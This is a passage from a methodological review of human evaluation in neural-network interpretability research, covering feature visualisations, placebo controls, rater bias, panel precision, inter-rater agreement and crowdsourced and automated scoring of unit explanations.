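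The researchers attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, which makes its neurons a worse picture of what it has learned. As evidence, they applied the Hoyer index to the directions, which ranges from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a direction along a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's directions mix more neurons. This evidence is indirect, and the abstract of the 2026 journal version by Colin and colleagues describes the network's representations only as "potentially more superposed".

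The first experiment also helps check the earlier ranking, because its neuron condition repeats the task that Zimmermann and colleagues used. Participants scored 78.8% on nearly the same ResNet-50 neurons, compared with 83% in the earlier study, a figure that Colin and colleagues had read off a chart. If 78.8% replaced 83%, ResNet-50 would rank below ViT-B/32, which scored 80%, before any correction for elimination. This doesn't settle the order either, because the new participants came from another platform and might also have scored lower on ViT-B/32.

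### Placebos for ratings

Placebo controls are at least as important when participants rate their own understanding. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. An example is "The network chose this picture because it activated the unit more", which only repeats what choosing means. An actionable explanation gives people something they can use, such as "this unit responds to vertical stripes". Comparing both types with a no-explanation condition separates the effect of receiving any explanation from the effect of its content.

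Suppose a study of this kind produced the following invented results:

| Explanation | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 60% |
| Placebic | 3.5 | 60% |
| Actionable | 3.7 | 70% |

The actionable explanation raises self-rated understanding by 0.7 points, but the placebic explanation in the middle row raises it by 0.5, so the content adds only 0.2. A study that collected only ratings and had no placebo would have attributed all 0.7 points to the content, more than three times its real effect on ratings. The content still has a large effect on accuracy, which the placebic explanation does not change.

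Feature visualisations could easily have a placebo effect of this kind, because they are colourful and look technical. In the nine-network study, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when they had photographs as references, but for at most two networks when they had visualisations. People were therefore poor at judging when a visualisation had helped them, which makes it harder to tell from ratings alone whether they are responding to what the image shows or just to having an image.

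## Bias and noise in ratings from small panels

A placebo effect on ratings is a bias, an error that pushes most ratings in the same direction. Noise makes some ratings too high and others too low. Averaging over more raters reduces noise because the errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce bias.

Suppose feature visualisations don't help people, but participants rate their understanding 0.3 points higher with them because they sense that the researchers want that result. Suppose also that the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8. If 10 participants give an average benefit of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the researchers would probably draw no conclusion. With the same average from 400 participants, it runs from 0.22 to 0.38, and the researchers would report a benefit that doesn't exist.

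### Raters with a stake in the result

Researchers often rate the units in their own papers. They know what to look for, but they also want their method to do well, which can easily turn a "Maybe" into a "Yes". The usual remedies are to hide where each item came from and to recruit outside raters.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used both its authors and non-experts as raters. The authors rated 640 displays per layer, drawn at random from SAE directions and single neurons, without knowing which was which. Following a protocol from earlier work on SAEs in language models, they scored "Yes" as 1, "Maybe" as 0.5 and "No" as 0, and added a brief explanation. Because they knew the field well and might still have been biased, they also recruited the panel of 16 non-experts. Both groups rated the SAE directions as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer,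 so author bias is unlikely to explain the result.

Even with the labels hidden, an expert who expects single neurons to respond to several unrelated things may guess that a jumbled set of pictures came from a neuron. The non-experts were less likely to have this expectation, so their ratings are better evidence. The displays also included an image class, which may have suggested an interpretation, much as the labels did in VITAL's questionnaire. But raters saw the class for both neurons and directions, so it more likely raised all the ratings than produced the difference between the two.

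Blinding is harder with feature visualisations because each method has its own style. Someone who has read about MACO or VITAL may recognise their images. Researchers can remove file names, use one image size and shuffle the order, but making the styles alike would change what they want people to rate. Outside raters may notice two styles, but they don't know which one the researchers invented.

A simple way to check whether raters can tell the methods apart is to ask them at the end which method they think made each image. If two methods are equally common and raters guess right 65 times out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 74%. This is above the 50% expected by chance, so they could partly tell the methods apart. It doesn't prove that the knowledge affected their ratings, because raters who assume that clearer images come from the newer method will often guess right if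 its images really are clearer.

### Wishing to please the experimenter

In a study that compares ratings with and without visualisations, nobody can be blind to the condition. Most participants will guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. Small panels often consist of students or colleagues, who are probably more likely to do this than anonymous crowdworkers because they know the experimenter.

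Anonymous answers, as in the online survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, help discourage participants from raising their ratings to please the experimenter. So do an instruction such as "some of these images may not be useful" and a session leader who doesn't know the hypothesis. A placebo image also helps if participants expect as much from it as from the real one. Adding a task with a right answer, such as choosing the correct photograph, is more reliable than any of these because participants can't answer correctly just by wanting to please the experimenter.

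### Personal use of the scale

Some raters answer "Yes" where others would answer "Maybe". Suppose a lenient rater gives SAE directions an average of 0.9 and neurons 0.7, while a strict rater gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Both rate the directions 0.2 higher. If the lenient rater had seen only directions and the strict rater only neurons, the directions would have appeared 0.6 better. With the assignments swapped, they would have appeared 0.2 worse.

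A within-subject comparison avoids this because general leniency, like general skill, drops out of the difference between a person's two averages.

Subtraction doesn't remove differences in how much of the scale people use. A rater who gives only 3s and 4s can show a difference of at most 1 point, while someone who uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 can show a difference of up to 4, so the second rater has much more influence on the average.

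Researchers can reduce differences in how people use the rating scale by showing everyone the same examples of very clear and very unclear units before the study. They can also standardise the ratings afterwards, by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by that person's standard deviation. Standardising is safe only if everyone rated the same or comparable units. Otherwise a person who saw clearer units would look like a lenient rater, and standardising would remove a real difference between the units.

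### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers can also introduce bias by excluding participants after collecting the ratings. Chiaburu and colleagues began with 21 participants and kept 16. After collecting the responses, they removed participants whose descriptions of both units were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know" or "an object part".

As in Sixt and colleagues' study, such a rule may remove people for whom the explanation didn't work. Someone who answers "I don't know" may have studied the images closely and found no pattern.

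Excluding five people could have raised the average correlations substantially. For the remaining 16, predicted activations correlated with the true ones at 0.51 on average for one unit and 0.63 for the other. If the excluded people's predictions had shown no correlation, the averages across all 21 would have been 0.39 and 0.48. This assumption is pessimistic, since people can sometimes match images without being able to name what the images have in common.

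The exclusions don't explain the paper's finding that a language model did better than people on this task, because removing people who struggled would, if anything, have raised the human scores and narrowed the gap.

The best remedy is to fix the exclusion rule before collecting data, as Colin and colleagues did, and to base it on something other than how well the person understood the explanation. Failing an easy attention check is a better reason for exclusion than giving a vague description. If researchers discover a problem they hadn't foreseen, they can report the result both with and without the affected participants.

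### How precise a small panel is

Suppose $R$ raters each rate the same $U$ units once. Ratings vary because some raters are more generous than others and because some units are clearer than others. They also vary for other reasons, such as a lapse of attention or one person's difficulty with one particular unit. If the variances from these three sources are $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the overall mean is

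$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RU}$$

Take variances of 0.25 for raters, 0.64 for units and 1.0 for everything else. Five raters and 20 units give $0.05 + 0.032 + 0.01 = 0.092$, and the standard error is the square root, 0.30. The table shows what happens with other panels:

| Raters | Units | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.27 |
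| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited | 0.18 |

Doubling the raters helps more than doubling the units here because the rater term, 0.05, is the largest of the three. With 20 raters and five units, doubling the units would help more. Beyond a certain point, adding only raters or only units helps very little.

The 100 ratings in the first row are correlated, because a generous rater raises 20 of them and a clear unit raises five. They therefore estimate the average only as precisely as 21 independent ratings would. The total variance of a single rating is $0.25 + 0.64 + 1.0 = 1.89$, so treating all 100 as independent would give a standard error of $\sqrt{1.89/100} = 0.14$, less than half its real value.

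A mixed model with random effects for raters and units avoids this mistake, but it has to estimate the variances from the data, and with five raters its estimate of the variance between raters is very rough. Even if researchers could observe each rater's leniency exactly, the true variance could plausibly be from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

The formula is for the average rating in a single condition. If two separate panels of five raters each rate one of two visualisation methods on the same 20 units, the difference between the average ratings has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times (0.05 + 0.01)} = 0.35$. The units' general clarity cancels, but the raters' leniency doesn't. If one panel of five rates both methods, leniency cancels too, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01} = 0.14$.

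This second figure is optimistic because it assumes that every rater prefers one method to the other by the same amount on every unit. If the size of the preference has a variance of 0.1 between raters and 0.1 between units, the standard error is 0.21, which is still much lower than with separate panels.

### Many answers about two units

A large number of answers can hide how small a sample is, as in Chiaburu and colleagues' survey. Each participant marked 16 patches in each of 10 images for each of two units, or 320 patches in total. The 16 people in the analysis therefore made about 5,000 judgements, but all about the same two units.

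With the variances from the example above, 16 raters and two units give a rating a standard error of 0.61, twice that for five raters and 20 units. Variation between units alone contributes 0.57, and recruiting more raters can't reduce that. The survey has the same limitation, although these exact numbers don't apply to it because it measured correlations instead of ratings.

The two units were also probably easier than most. They were among the most active directions of an SAE trained on bird photographs. One responded to tree branches and the other to water, and most participants identified both concepts. Even so, participants' success in predicting activations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for the water unit. The study is a useful check that people can do the task, but it provides little evidence about the other 12,286 directions in the SAE.

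### When agreement is only chance

A panel can give a precise average even if its members disagree about individual units, so researchers often report agreement separately. Raw percentages can be misleading here. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 50 units is interpretable:

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 40 | 4 |
| Rater 1: no | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 42 units, or 84%. But each of them says yes to 44 units, or 88%. If they ignored the images and said yes at random 88% of the time, they would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 78.9\%$ of units anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore low:

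$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} = 0.24$$

If each rater had instead said yes to half of the units and the raters had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. The same percentage can therefore mean weak or fairly strong agreement, depending on how often raters choose each answer.

With three answer options, ordinary kappa gives a disagreement between "Yes" and "Maybe" the same weight as one between "Yes" and "No". Weighted kappa can count the milder disagreement half as much, which makes more sense for an ordered scale.

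Kappa is meaningful only if raters work independently. In the residual replacement study, the authors also wrote interpretations for about 6,600 SAE directions and refined them by repeatedly checking one another's work. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but agreement reached afterwards would not show how ambiguous the images had been.

### More units or more answers per unit

Researchers with a fixed budget can test many units briefly or a few units thoroughly. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2 to decide between the two. They calculated the average interpretability score from all the data, 0.5555, and then simulated cheaper studies by randomly discarding some of it, 200 times for each design. The table shows how much the resulting scores varied:

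| Data kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all answers | 0.029 |
| 30 units, all answers | 0.014 |
| 60 units, all answers | 0.006 |
| 80 units, one image and one trial each | 0.038 |
| 80 units, one image and three trials each | 0.028 |
| 80 units, ten images with one trial each | 0.008 |

Scores from 30 units with all their answers were more stable than scores from 80 units with three answers each. The researchers conclude that covering more units matters more than repeating judgements.

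The conclusion is right, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Its rows use different numbers of answers, so they don't compare two ways of dividing the same total among units. The least stable design, with one answer for each of 80 units, is the closest to what the researchers recommend, but it did badly mainly because it used so few answers.

The score for 60 units also looks more precise than it is. Any 60 of the 80 units will have an average close to that of all 80, because they make up most of the set. The three spreads for smaller sets of units are roughly what would be expected if each simulated study drew units without replacement. If the 60 units were sampled from the thousands in a network, their average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, more than twice the figure in the table.

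A better reason to prefer more units comes from the variance formula. Suppose researchers can afford $N$ answers and collect $m$ for each unit, each from a different person. Ignoring differences in leniency, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N}$$

This is smallest when $m = 1$. With the variances used earlier, 100 answers about 100 different units give a standard error of 0.13, while 100 answers about 10 units give 0.27. Colin and colleagues also point out that repetition gives a more precise result for the chosen units, but only more units make the sample more representative of the network.

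Researchers still need several answers per unit to find out which individual units are interpretable or to measure agreement. Repetition can also take less time than the formula implies, since a participant who has already studied a unit's reference images can answer another question about it quickly.

### Choosing which images to show a crowd

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) use crowdworkers to evaluate automatically generated text explanations of units, such as "lizard". Workers see an explanation and 15 photographs, and select the photographs that contain the concept. They don't have to say whether the explanation is convincing, so there is less room for leniency or politeness. Researchers could use the same method to evaluate descriptions that people write after seeing a feature visualisation.

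The score is the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept across a dataset. Most earlier crowdsourced studies tested only whether an explanation fits the photographs that activate a unit most. An explanation such as "animal" could do well on that test even if the unit doesn't respond to most animals. The correlation would reveal this problem, but labelling all 50,000 photographs in the dataset would cost about $600 per explanation.

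Choosing photographs at random would be cheaper but wouldn't work well for rare concepts. If lizards appear in 50 of the 50,000 photographs, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none. The researchers therefore choose the photographs that are likely to affect the correlation most. Let $\bar a$ be a photograph's activation and $\bar c$ its concept label, each expressed as a distance from the mean in standard deviations. The ideal probability of choosing a photograph $x$ is

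$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

The true label is unknown until someone looks at the photograph, so the researchers use an estimate from SigLIP instead. They draw a photograph according to this formula 80% of the time and completely at random otherwise.

The sample now contains far too many lizards, so the researchers weight each photograph to correct for this. If a photograph was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, it counts one twentieth as much. Because of the random draws, SigLIP can't exclude any photograph, and no photograph counts more than five times as much as it would under random sampling.

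### Combining ratings from careless workers

Crowdworkers gave the wrong label about 23% of the time in a validation study. At that error rate, false positives far outnumber correct detections when a concept is rare. If one worker labelled all 50,000 photographs, 50 of which show a lizard, they would correctly mark about 38 of those 50 but also wrongly mark nearly 11,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues combine several people's answers by calculating the probability that the concept is present, rather than by taking a majority vote. They start with a prior probability and update it for each answer. With a 23% error rate, a "yes" is $0.77/0.23 = 3.35$ times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent, so each "yes" multiplies the odds that it is present by 3.35 and each "no" divides them by 3.35.

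Suppose two of three workers say that a photograph contains a lizard. A majority vote would count it as one. The table shows the calculated probability for three different priors:

| Prior probability | Two yes, one no | Three yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 66% |
| 50% | 77% | 97% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.7% |

The researchers can use a prior of 5% for every photograph or take a separate prior for each one from SigLIP. If they use SigLIP's priors, the result combines human and machine judgement.

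The researchers report that choosing photographs with SigLIP cuts the number needed about 13-fold, and that combining ratings in this way cuts the ratings needed per photograph about 3-fold. Together the two techniques make a study about 40 times cheaper. They evaluated 1,000 explanations, with 180 photographs and three workers for each, for $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

These savings are estimates from simulations and a test on 10 neurons whose explanations matched known image categories. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and estimated an error rate of only 13%. At that rate, a single "yes" would multiply the odds by 6.7 instead of 3.35. The savings and the probabilities may therefore be quite different for vaguer concepts, such as an odd texture.

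The calculation also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If most people mistake a salamander for a lizard, three matching answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. This is a bias, and asking more people would only increase the calculated confidence in the wrong label. A related problem, noted in the earlier version, is that crowdworkers lack specialist knowledge, so the evaluation may favour simple explanations over more technical ones.

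### Which explanation method did best

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Linear Explanations had the highest correlation overall. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. Two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did not outperform simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to explanations that vary in quality and are too specific because the methods focus on the most strongly activating images.

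Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2, which means that the presence of the named concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the shortfall is inevitable because the label is either yes or no and many units respond to more than one concept, but this is still a poor result for explanations that may read convincingly.

Here too, researchers were evaluating their own work, since members of the team had developed three of the five methods, including the winner. Their preferences could have influenced the choice of metric and models, but hardly the crowdworkers, who only judged what was in the photographs. Linear Explanations was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations, which is what the correlation measures. The metric is reasonable, but someone who only needs to know what activates a unit most strongly might prefer another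 method.

SigLIP's role is a more serious concern because it helped produce the winning explanations, select the five methods from a longer list, choose the photographs and combine the ratings. If it makes systematic mistakes, the explanations and the evaluation may share them. As a partial check, the 2025 version also combined the ratings without SigLIP's priors. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the runner-up on the vision transformer fell from 0.052 to 0.028. SigLIP therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, but it may exaggerate the size of the lead.

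### Replacing the raters with a program

Even a study that is 40 times cheaper can cover only a small fraction of a network's units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed an automated alternative in *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (2024). According to Colin and colleagues, it replaces people's judgements in the forced-choice task with a measure of how similar two images look. In simplified form, a program can choose the query image that looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the weakly activating ones.

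The resulting scores correlate with those from people. They also suggest that networks differ mainly in how many of their units are very hard to interpret, a difference that a small sample could easily miss. If 5% of a network's units are impossible to understand, a study of 20 random units has a 36% chance of including none of them.

A similarity measure is still only a substitute for choosing correctly, and a program that compares query images with the weakly activating references can choose by elimination, just as people do. The measure also can't test whether someone could describe the unit, or whether a visualisation that looks unlike any photograph would still give a person the right idea.

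Chiaburu and colleagues' method is meant to measure more directly how well a unit can be explained. It divides each photograph into 16 patches and uses one model to describe each patch in words. A language model then takes some of the descriptions along with the unit's activations, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict the activations of patches in other photographs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

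Shuffling the patch descriptions, a kind of placebo control, reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the method uses the content of the images. In the human survey, the language model's score for an image correlated with the participants' score at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), but this result comes from only 14 images. Both the model and the participants did better on the water unit than on the branches unit. That difference alone could produce a positive correlation, even if the model couldn't predict which images people would find harder within each unit.

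The language model also did better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. It is a useful predictor of activations but a questionable replacement for people, because it may succeed on units that people can't understand. A poor patch description or a weak language model can also lower the score of a clear unit. The smallest model that Chiaburu and colleagues tried scored 0.20 on the SAE for which a larger one scored 0.35.

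In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly criticise methods that generate an explanation and then test it, because the score mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the unit. A program can rate millions of units, so noise is no longer much of a problem. But rating more units doesn't remove any systematic difference between the program's judgements and people's, and measuring that difference requires human answers on far more than two units.
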